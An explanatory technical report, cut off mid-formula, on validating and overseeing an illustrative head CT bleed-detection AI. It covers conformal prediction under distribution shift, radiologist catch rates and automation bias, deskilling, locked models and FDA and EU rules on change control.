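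- *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic cancer samples from another group of patients. With a target of 95%, none covered more than about 85%.
- In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data, coverage was close to the 90% target on validation data but ranged from 12% to 100% on later test data.
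- Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, moved five kidney disease models from an Indian dataset to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, against a target of 90%.

Eniolade's test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so every patient received the same filled-in values for them, and kidney disease was much rarer there than in the original data. The results are a poor estimate of what would happen in a typical new hospital, but they show how little warning the method can give when its assumption fails. One model returned a single, apparently certain answer for each of the 97 patients and was right about only 24% of them.

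A labelled sample from the new hospital would have revealed this before anyone used the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that label quality matters too. Their guarantee for the low-risk group failed on a second set of scans, which a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The calibration labels came from routine radiology reports, which are more likely to miss abnormalities.

Prediction sets that contain the right answer may still be of little use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the opinions of several experts on each image. The sets reliably included the correct class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely. The head CT software would have a similar problem if it gave both answers for so many scans that radiologists ignored it.

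### Errors the model makes with confidence

Thresholds, calibration, deferral and ordinary conformal prediction all start from the model's score. If a scan with a bleed and a scan of a healthy brain both score 0.002, any rule that uses only the score must treat them alike, deferring both or neither.

Better calibration doesn't remove this limit. At the lower operating threshold, the head CT software leaves 15,240 scans unflagged, and 40 of them show a bleed. If the model gave each of those scans a probability of 0.26%, it would be perfectly calibrated for the group but still miss all 40. To bring those 40 to a radiologist's attention using the score, the software would have to flag or defer all 15,240.

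Some models are also far too confident when they are wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that answer questions about brain MRI scans, in which the average stated confidence in wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. A rule that deferred answers with confidence below 0.80 would have missed many of those errors.

Catching a model's confident errors requires information from outside the model, such as a radiologist's reading or the output of other software. Cheuy, Na and colleagues describe a Stanford system in which a group of separate models checks a bleeding detector's output in real time. A company that relies on such a check should count how many of the detector's confident misses the other models find.

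## Human oversight as a risk control

Because a radiologist looks at the scan rather than the model's score, they can find a bleed that the model missed with high confidence. A manufacturer that counts the radiologist's reading as a risk control is claiming that the radiologist will notice the model's error in time to prevent harm and will be able to correct it.

When the software raises a false alarm, the radiologist knows where to look and only has to decide whether there is a bleed. When it misses a bleed, it displays nothing, so the radiologist has to find the bleed without a prompt. In its second draft, ISO (2026) advises manufacturers to include such "silent" failures in the overall residual risk because they can remain undetected.

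### What the overseer needs

Oversight of the head CT software depends on five conditions. This example and its figures are again illustrative.

| What the radiologist needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Information: the full scan, the patient's history and a list of the bleeds the model tends to miss | The viewer opens only the slices that the software has marked |
| Competence: the skill to recognise a bleed without help | A junior doctor covers the night shift alone |
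| Time: a reading while treatment can still help | An unflagged scan waits six hours in the queue |
| Authority: the power to disagree with the software | The hospital demands a written justification for every disagreement |
| Attention: a real search for blood | The radiologist only glances at unflagged scans |

All five conditions have to hold for the same scan. If each held for 95% of the model's misses and they failed independently, all five would hold for 77% of the misses (0.95⁵). But failures tend to occur together, since a busy night reduces both time and attention. This raises the overall figure above 77% but concentrates the failures in the busiest hours.

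Attention is probably the hardest to maintain, because the software is nearly always right about the scans it leaves unflagged. About 1 in 215 unflagged scans shows a bleed (80 of 17,180). A radiologist who reads ten of them a day would see a bleed the software missed about once a month, and a radiologist who also overlooked it might not find out until the patient came back.

### Article 14 and the ISO draft

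*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (here, the hospital) to carry out, or do both. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected performance;
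- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers information, authority and much of competence, but it doesn't mention time. The last two abilities are also of little use against a missed bleed, because a radiologist must notice that a result is wrong before overriding it, and pressing a stop button doesn't help find the bleed.

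The AI Act's article on human oversight addresses attention only by requiring awareness of automation bias. A provider might argue that a training slide about the bias is enough, but a tired radiologist can know about it and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the limits of this awareness duty and how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The division matters because the hospital, as deployer, controls many causes of inattention, such as staffing and shift length.

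Article 14 doesn't define how often oversight must succeed to count as effective. A manufacturer could set a figure itself, as one of the test thresholds that Article 9 requires.

The ISO draft ranks human oversight as a protective measure, above warnings and training, but its wording on how to verify that oversight is weak. Testing the model "is required" to verify that the device meets its acceptance criteria, while usability evaluation "can be used" to verify, for example, that an intervention feature works. ISO 14971 still requires evidence that the control works, so only the method of verification is optional.

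Usability evaluations are often small, which suits their usual purpose of finding confusing screens and buttons but makes them less suited to measuring how often people catch errors. Suppose 15 radiologists each read one scan with a bleed that the model missed. To show that radiologists catch more than 80% of such bleeds, all 15 would have to catch theirs. If the true rate were 90%, there would be only a 21% chance of all 15 doing so.

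### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the overseeing human corrects. For missed bleeds, it applies to the 80 that the model fails to flag each year. Radiologists can also introduce errors by dismissing flags on real bleeds. If c is the catch rate on missed bleeds and w is the share of the 920 correct flags that radiologists wrongly override, the number of bleeds missed in a year is

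80 × (1 − c) + 920 × w

Of 1,000 bleeds, the software alone misses 80 and radiologists alone miss 40. If radiologists catch 96% of the bleeds the software misses and wrongly override 1% of its correct detections, radiologists and software together miss about 12 bleeds (3.2 + 9.2). If radiologists catch only 60% of the software's misses, the combined total rises to about 41, which is slightly worse than radiologists working alone.

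| Catch rate on the model's misses | Bleeds missed if radiologists override 1% of correct flags | Bleeds missed if they override 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 12 | 31 |
| 90% | 17 | 36 |
| 80% | 25 | 44 |
| 60% | 41 | 60 |

To stay within the manufacturer's limit of 25 missed bleeds, radiologists need a catch rate of about 80% and must override no more than 1% of correct flags. Each additional percentage point of correct flags overridden adds 9.2 missed bleeds, the same increase as an 11.5-point fall in the catch rate. If radiologists overrode 3% of correct flags, they would miss 28 bleeds even with a perfect catch rate.

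A manufacturer cannot work out the catch rate from the radiologists' general accuracy alone. Working alone, the radiologists find 960 of 1,000 bleeds, but the manufacturer can assume that they will find 96% of the 80 that the model misses only if those 80 are no harder for radiologists than other bleeds. Even before the software influences the radiologists, their catch rate could be anywhere from 50%, if all 40 bleeds that they miss on their own are among the model's 80, to 100%, if none are.

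Accuracy with the software can mislead too. A radiologist who accepted every correct flag and dismissed every false alarm, but never found a bleed that the model missed, would have a catch rate of zero. That radiologist would still be right about 19,920 of the 20,000 scans, an accuracy of 99.6%.

A useful device can end up doing no good if radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully. Suppose that, of the 40 bleeds radiologists miss without the software, 20 are among the 80 the model misses and 20 are among the 920 it flags. On their own, they therefore find 60 of the model's 80 misses, or 75%. The flags reduce their misses among the 920 from 20 to about 9. If they read unflagged scans as carefully as before, they miss about 29 bleeds in all, which is better than 40 but still over the limit. If the lack of a flag reassures them and they find only 60% of the bleeds the model misses, they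 miss 12 more, for a total of about 41, which is no better than reading without the software.

A lower operating threshold leaves radiologists fewer bleeds to catch. At 96% sensitivity, the model misses 40 bleeds, and catching about 62% of them would meet the limit if wrongful overrides stayed at 1%. That rate might rise, because only a fifth of the flags would be correct and radiologists might dismiss them more quickly. The 40 missed bleeds would also tend to be the faintest, which are harder for radiologists to find.

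### Experiments on automation bias

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

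| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, and even the most experienced group falls far short of 80%. But the review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI system. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size in a hospital could be quite different. A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would give its users less reason to doubt it.

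In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times.

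This is encouraging for a hospital with experienced staff, although each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. The result concerns false alarms, where the AI shows the reader exactly what to check. It may not apply to missed bleeds, where the AI flags nothing to check and experienced readers may move on.

People also change their minds for good reasons after seeing an AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as they cited greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Changes in confidence alone are more worrying for oversight, because the resident becomes more certain without necessarily having seen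 anything new. However, these are the residents' own explanations, which may be wrong.

The opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, leads people to reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes both tendencies and notes that recent studies question the premise that people and AI will correct each other's mistakes. For the head CT software, automation bias lowers c and aversion raises w. Training that only tells radiologists to be more sceptical could therefore improve c but worsen w.

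There is less evidence about language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that their fluent, confident text could make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. One simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), gave residents a numerical risk estimate for breast images and a written "AI interpretation", which was sometimes wrong. It counted any response that matched a wrong suggestion as automation bias. This count includes residents who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it means little without readings of the same cases by residents who had no advice.

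### Designing a test of the catch rate

The manufacturer of the head CT software wants to show that radiologists catch more than 80% of the model's misses. If the true rate is 90%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing and a 10% chance of wrongly failing, the number of readings it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 1.282 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)]² ≈ 109

The radiologists pass if they find at least 95 of the 109 bleeds. Their test needs far fewer bleeds than the 487 in the model's test because it has to distinguish 80% from 90%, which is a wider gap than 88% to 92%.

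The calculation assumes independent readings, which the company is unlikely to have. Some radiologists are better than others, and some bleeds are hard for everyone. If R radiologists each read the same K missed scans, the effective number of independent readings is

1 ÷ [ρᵣ ÷ R + ρₖ ÷ K + (1 − ρᵣ − ρₖ) ÷ (R × K)]

Here ρᵣ is the correlation between two readings by the same radiologist, and ρₖ is the correlation between two readings of the same scan. The table is based on assumed values of 0.05 and 0.20, respectively.

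| Radiologists | Missed scans | Total readings | Effective readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 32 |
| 6 | 120 | 720 | 91 |
| 24 | 30 | 720 | 102 |
| 12 | 60 | 720 | 117 |

Only the last of these designs provides the 109 effective readings the company needs. A study with 110 readings of only 10 scans would look large enough but provide far fewer effective readings. The company can't know the two correlations in advance, so it should estimate them from a small pilot study and allow some margin.

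The 60 scans should be real misses by the version of the model that the company plans to sell. If the company instead took any scans with bleeds and hid the model's flags, most of the bleeds would be easy to see, and the measured catch rate would be too high. Real misses take longer to collect. The test on 487 bleeds would yield about 39 misses, so finding 60 would take about 750 bleeds, or 15,000 consecutive scans.

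How often the model errs in the study also affects how carefully radiologists search the scans. In the hospital, the model misses a bleed in 1 of every 250 scans. If a fifth of the scans in the study were misses, radiologists would soon learn not to trust the software and search more carefully than they do at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern that AI triage can concentrate cancers in one reading list, which may subconsciously change how readily radiologists report an abnormality.

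At the natural frequency, however, radiologists would have to read 180,000 scans to produce 720 readings of missed scans, which would take the network nine years. The company could spread the study over several networks or mix stored misses into the ordinary queue at a higher rate. At a rate of one in 25, the study would need 18,000 scans, a little under a year's work. If the company also ran part of the study at one in 100, it could see whether the catch rate fell as errors became rarer. The hospital would need to mark the added scans, without radiologists seeing the marks, so that the reports stayed out of patients' records and nobody acted on them.

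Each radiologist should read every test scan twice, once with the software and once without, several weeks apart and in random order. The readings without the software show how hard the bleeds are to see. If radiologists find 75% of the bleeds without the software and 60% with it, the software is distracting or falsely reassuring them, and the company might try a different display. If they find 60% both times, the bleeds are hard to see, and the company needs a better model or a lower operating threshold.

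The study also needs scans with correctly flagged bleeds, to measure how often readers wrongly override the device. Showing that this override rate is below 2% when it is really 1% takes about 1,280 independent readings, far more than are needed to measure the catch rate. Showing this wouldn't be enough on its own, because with an override rate of 2%, the catch rate would have to be 92%. A better criterion combines the two measurements into one estimate of the total number of missed bleeds and requires its confidence interval to lie entirely below 25.

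### The MASAI screening trial

The strongest evidence for combining AI with human readers comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

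The final results cover interval cancers, which are found between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard care, meaning that the trial ruled out a result worse by more than a set margin. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

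Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening isn't much worse, even though many of the mammograms had one reader instead of two. It doesn't prove that AI-supported screening misses fewer cancers.

Unlike the experiments with wrong suggestions, MASAI tested a working AI system, with its natural error rate, in ordinary screening. When the AI gave a low score to a mammogram with cancer, the radiologist had to catch the mistake alone. The overall screening results were still acceptable, despite any automation bias this caused.

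The trial can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group used AI alone and the trial didn't separately test how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected. This may not matter for a decision about the whole screening programme, but it does for a hospital that wants to copy the arrangement with less experienced readers or a different AI system.

Results from one setting may not carry over to another, as the University of Alabama's less favourable findings on head CT scans suggest. A trial like MASAI could settle the question for the invented device, but it would have to be almost as large. It would need about 49,000 scans in each group to show a fall from 40 missed bleeds to 25 in every 20,000 scans, with the same error rates as in the catch-rate study. Those 98,000 scans are about five years' work for the network, and investigators would also have to follow up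 patients to find the bleeds that everyone missed.

### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured at release can fall later if clinicians get out of practice. Finding a bleed that the model has missed depends entirely on the radiologist's own skill.

The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 study in Poland, in which Budzyń and colleagues asked whether using AI in colonoscopies affects those done without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The AI highlights possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers examined 1,443 procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres, according to The Decoder.

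The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards (95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

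If using a bleeding detector reduced radiologists' odds of finding a bleed unaided by the same proportion, they would miss 57 of 1,000 bleeds instead of 40 whenever the software was out of service. This only illustrates the possible scale, because colonoscopy also depends on how the doctor moves the instrument, and the number of adenomas varies between patient groups.

The study covered one AI system and was observational, so something besides the use of AI may have changed over the same period. For example, once AI was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients among the procedures without it. Adjusting for age and sex would remove only part of that difference. The interval is also wide enough to include a decline too small to matter much.

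By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. Both results could be right, because a doctor who studies each highlighted polyp may learn from the software, while one who waits for the highlight may search less. A manufacturer should treat loss of skill as a plausible risk and measure it.

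The ISO draft leaves the upkeep of users' skills to the instructions, so how well the radiologists read scans depends partly on whether the hospital follows the manual. A hospital could make their reading more reliable by having them read some scans without the software every month and counting the bleeds they miss. The radiologists usually miss 2 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, so a decline would take a long time to detect from ordinary scans alone. Testing them on stored scans with known bleeds would detect it sooner.

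### When the model is more accurate than its overseer

Oversight seems most natural when the expert outperforms the machine, as with the invented device, but in a growing number of tests the reverse is true. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

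Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were simulated and that the study didn't include teams of specialists or measure patient outcomes. Even so, the gap is large enough that a hospital would have to ask what a generalist's review of such a system would add.

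Whether overrides help depends on how many errors they correct and how many they create. If the model is right with probability a, the overseer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers, oversight improves the result when

(1 − a) × c > a × w, or c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

If a model is right 83% of the time, physician review improves accuracy only when the share of wrong diagnoses the physician corrects is more than 4.9 times the share of correct diagnoses the physician spoils. A physician who spoiled 10% of the model's correct diagnoses would need to correct about 49% of its wrong ones to break even.

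The Microsoft study measured neither quantity, because the physicians and the system worked separately. Their overall accuracy is only weak evidence of either. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis after every disagreement would be only as accurate as a physician working alone, at 36% instead of the system's 83%. To do better than the system, the physician has to recognise when it is wrong.

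An overseer who is less accurate than the system can still catch its mistakes if people find them obvious. A nurse who could never match MAI-DxO at diagnosing a rare disease might notice that it had received another patient's blood results. This kind of oversight only requires the overseer to have information that the system lacks or to perform a check that it doesn't. It is also easier to justify than asking a generalist to repeat the whole diagnosis.

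Suppose a later version of the head CT model has a sensitivity of 99% and misses 10 bleeds a year. If radiologists catch 80% of those, 2 remain, but if they still override 1% of the 990 correct flags, they add about 10 more. The total is about 12, compared with 10 for the model alone, so radiologist review would do more harm than good for patients with bleeds. Reducing wrong overrides would then matter more than raising the catch rate.

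Removing the radiologist would be a poor response, because someone still has to dismiss the false alarms and look for the tumours and fractures that the software can't detect. A hospital could instead let the radiologist add findings freely but require a second opinion before dismissing one of the software's flags.

With the current model, radiologists would send about 1,909 dismissed flags to a colleague each year, including 1,900 false alarms and 9 real bleeds. At €10 a scan, that would cost about €19,000. If the colleague caught half of the real bleeds, each one caught would cost about €4,200, compared with €171,800 for the extra bleed found by a second reading of every unflagged scan. The colleague would know that the software had flagged the scan and might accept some false alarms as real, so this control would need to be tested separately.

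A hospital may also want a doctor to be accountable for each diagnosis, but that doesn't depend on the doctor catching errors. If the manufacturer claims that oversight lowers the risk, it needs evidence of how often doctors catch the system's errors and how often they override it, and new evidence when the model changes. Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That comparison could show where the two disagree and which is right. Measuring the effect of overrides would require another group of physicians who see the system's diagnosis before deciding.

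## Locked models and planned updates

A catch rate measured with one version of a model may not hold for the next, because the new version may miss different bleeds. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by locking the model so its parameters do not change in use.

Locking means that the model in the hospital is the one the manufacturer tested. If the head CT model had a sensitivity of 92% in a test in March, the result still describes the same model in December. (The figures for this device are again illustrative.) Locking also makes results easier to reproduce. When a patient returns with a bleed that the software didn't flag, an investigator can run the old scan through the same version and look for the cause. A locked model also avoids any faults that retraining might introduce.

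A locked model can still become less accurate when the conditions around it change. The hospital may buy new scanners, switch to thinner slices or start scanning patients with milder injuries. Radiologists may come to rely more on the software's flags. Any of these changes can increase the number of missed bleeds, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Locking also leaves existing errors in place, so a model that misses thin layers of blood next to the skull will keep missing them in every hospital that uses it.

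### How a locked model can still vary

A locked model can give different results for the same scan if something other than its parameters changes, such as the hardware. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a processor adds them can affect the total. In a common number format, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer combines the first two numbers first, because it rounds away the 1, but gives 1 if it combines the last two first. Two graphics processors may add numbers in different orders and therefore produce slightly different scores, which matters only for scans that score very close to the operating threshold.

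Changes in preprocessing can have larger effects. Before the model receives a scan, other software resizes the images and adjusts their brightness. An update to that software, or to the scanner's noise filter, changes the model's input. Some models also use random numbers to produce an output. For example, a language model may choose each word by weighted chance, so the same question can get different answers. If the model belongs to another company, that company may replace it.

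A manufacturer that claims locking as a risk control should therefore lock the whole processing chain, including the preprocessing and the operating threshold, and check that it stays unchanged. If the parameter file's digital fingerprint matches the original, the parameters are unchanged. To check the rest, the manufacturer can run a few hundred stored scans through each hospital's installation and compare the scores with those from the original test.

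### When the hospital changes and the model doesn't

Suppose the hospital network replaces half its scanners, and the model's sensitivity on the new ones is only 80%. The model now misses 140 bleeds a year instead of 80. If radiologists still catch 80% of its misses and wrongly override 1% of its correct flags, the model and radiologists together miss about 37 bleeds a year, up from about 25.

On the new scanners, radiologists miss more bleeds with the software (24 of 500) than without it (20 of 500). Turning the software off for those scanners would lower the total number of missed bleeds from 37 to about 33, but only an improved model could bring it back to 25.

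In the United States, a significant improvement normally needs a new submission to the FDA. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 151 days for the most common type of submission in 2024. If the network kept using the old model on all its scanners for that long, it would miss about 5 more bleeds than before the change, and about one more patient would suffer serious harm.

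*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that such reviews could create bottlenecks that delay improvements unless manufacturers can get changes authorised in advance. This is plausible, but the harm from delay has to be weighed against the faults that a review might find. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues more broadly that a fixed approval process does not suit AI because models evolve as they are exposed to new data. That reason applies to models that learn during use. A locked model stays the same until the manufacturer changes it, so the manufacturer can choose when to update it and can test the update before releasing it.

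### Retraining, redesign and continuous learning

ISO's 2025 draft distinguishes three ways of changing a model. The risks in the last column are examples for the head CT software.

| Type of change | What it involves | Risk it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Recalculating the parameters with new training data, which may include some or all of the old data | The new version misses bleeds that the old one flagged |
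| Redesign, which ISO calls "concept improvement" | Changing the underlying model, the training algorithm or the acceptance criteria, then repeating most or all of the development work | Earlier test results no longer apply, and the manufacturer may relax the criteria to suit the new model |
| Continuous learning | Adjusting the parameters continuously, using data from actual patients | The model in use is no longer the one that anyone tested |

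Retraining and continuous learning can both turn past mistakes into training data. Suppose the manufacturer takes its labels from the radiologists' reports. Of the 80 bleeds that the model misses each year, the radiologists also miss 16, which would enter the new training data labelled as healthy brains. The 80 missed bleeds are the most useful examples for improving the model, but one in five would teach it to repeat its mistake. An expert panel can correct the labels before retraining, whereas a model that learns continuously may have changed before anyone checks them.

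If retraining is necessary to manage a risk, the draft advises manufacturers to state in the risk management plan what will trigger it, how often they will check for the trigger, and what it will involve. For the head CT software, triggers could include the arrival of a new make of scanner or a measured decline in performance. The manufacturer can detect such a decline only by monitoring the device after release.

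### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get specific changes authorised before making them. Congress added such plans to US device law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out three parts that a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain, and the 2025 reissue kept them. The reissue also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A separate FDA draft proposes a policy on such plans for devices more generally.

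The three parts are a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The table shows how the manufacturer of the head CT software might complete them.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | The head CT software (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific, testable changes, with the reason for each and the expected frequency | Retrain once a year; add two makes of scanner |
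| Protocol: data | How the manufacturer will collect and label new data and keep test data away from developers | Scans from ten hospitals, with an outside contractor holding the test set |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining | Only the parameters may change |
| Protocol: performance | Measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Sensitivity less than 2 points below the original version's; newly missed bleeds no more than 2% of all bleeds |
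| Protocol: updates | How the manufacturer will install the update, inform users and monitor the device | A notice to radiologists about the kinds of bleed that the new version misses |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Whether training on the new scanners lowers sensitivity on the old ones |

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the plan describes that change and it follows the protocol. If a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

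The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces, because small declines can add up. If the protocol allowed each version to be 1 percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower the head CT model's sensitivity from 92% to 87%, below the 88% it had to exceed before release. Each update would pass the comparison with the previous version, but the comparison with the original would show the full decline.

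The plan must also state whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go. Updates tailored to each hospital could suit local scanners better, but a manufacturer supplying 50 hospitals might then have 50 models to test.

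### Changes outside the plan

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It may improve accuracy, add similar sources of data, such as another make of scanner, or add a limited new input such as the patient's age. The FDA gives several hypothetical examples of changes that would need a new submission:

- Software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to detect a collapsed lung as well. It is just as accurate at the new task, but the plan didn't include it.
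- An alarm for unstable patients turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this.
- A manufacturer adapts software for doctors who examine skin lesions so that patients can use it themselves.
- A manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

In the last example, the plan covered the change, but the evidence for it was not what the FDA had agreed to. For the head CT software, the plan would not cover detecting tumours or removing unflagged scans from the radiologists' queue. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too, so a manufacturer can't relax an acceptance criterion after a disappointing test.

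### Planned changes in the EU

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the original assessment.

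This resembles the American approach, and the definition of a substantial modification also leaves room for planned retraining of a locked model. But the Act has nothing as detailed as the FDA's protocol, and according to the Johner Institute, no harmonised standards under the EU device regulation specifically cover machine learning.

Under the device regulation, once a notified body has approved a device's design, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The regulation currently makes no exception for changes planned in advance. Yearly retraining of the head CT model could therefore still need a notified body's approval in Europe, even if it needed no new submission in the United States and no new assessment under the AI Act.

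### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues found change control plans in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans on 4 December that year, so the figures mostly reflect what manufacturers did before then. The share may have risen since.

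The count shows only that a plan exists. A plan that allows a single change with a strict numerical test would count the same as one that allows several loosely described improvements. Researchers could compare plans if manufacturers followed the FDA's recommendation to summarise the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements in public documents.

### Two versions with the same sensitivity

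Suppose the manufacturer retrains the head CT model and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 bleeds. Each version misses 80, so both have a sensitivity of 92%. Only 40 of the bleeds are missed by both, so each version misses 40 that the other detects. Comparing the averages would not reveal this difference.

| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 880 | 40 | 920 |
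| Old version misses | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version flags 40 bleeds that the old one missed, and misses 40 that the old one flagged. The manufacturer could learn this only from a paired comparison, which matches the two versions' results for each patient. Testing the versions on different patients would have given it only the totals.

Even a paired study can hide the exchange if it reports only the difference in sensitivity. With b newly flagged bleeds, c newly missed bleeds and n bleeds in all, the difference and its approximate 95% margin are

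(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here the result is 0 ± 1.75 percentage points. The new version would pass a test that requires ruling out a fall of 2 points or more, but it would fail the plan's other criterion, because the newly missed bleeds make up 4% of the total and the limit is 2%.

The exchange can leave more bleeds undetected even though the model is exactly as sensitive as before, because radiologists have learned, from experience and from the manual, where the old version tends to fail. Suppose they still catch 80% of the 40 bleeds that both versions miss, but only 60% of the 40 that are newly missed. They then miss 8 + 16 = 24 of these bleeds, plus about 9 whose flags they wrongly dismiss, for a total of about 33, well over the limit of 25. The total could instead fall if the newly missed bleeds were easier for radiologists to see. The manufacturer therefore needs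 to look at the scans of the 40 newly missed bleeds, and probably measure the catch rate again.

A third option is to run both versions and flag a scan if either does. Together they would miss only 40 bleeds. Each version produces 1,900 false alarms, so if half of these were common to both, the pair would produce 2,850. Lowering the old version's operating threshold would also reduce its misses to 40, but it would produce 3,800 false alarms. The combination would still be a new device configuration that needed its own test.

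The number of bleeds needed for a paired test depends on how often the versions disagree. To rule out a fall of 2 points, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing and a 90% chance of passing if the true sensitivities are equal, the manufacturer needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d ÷ 0.02²

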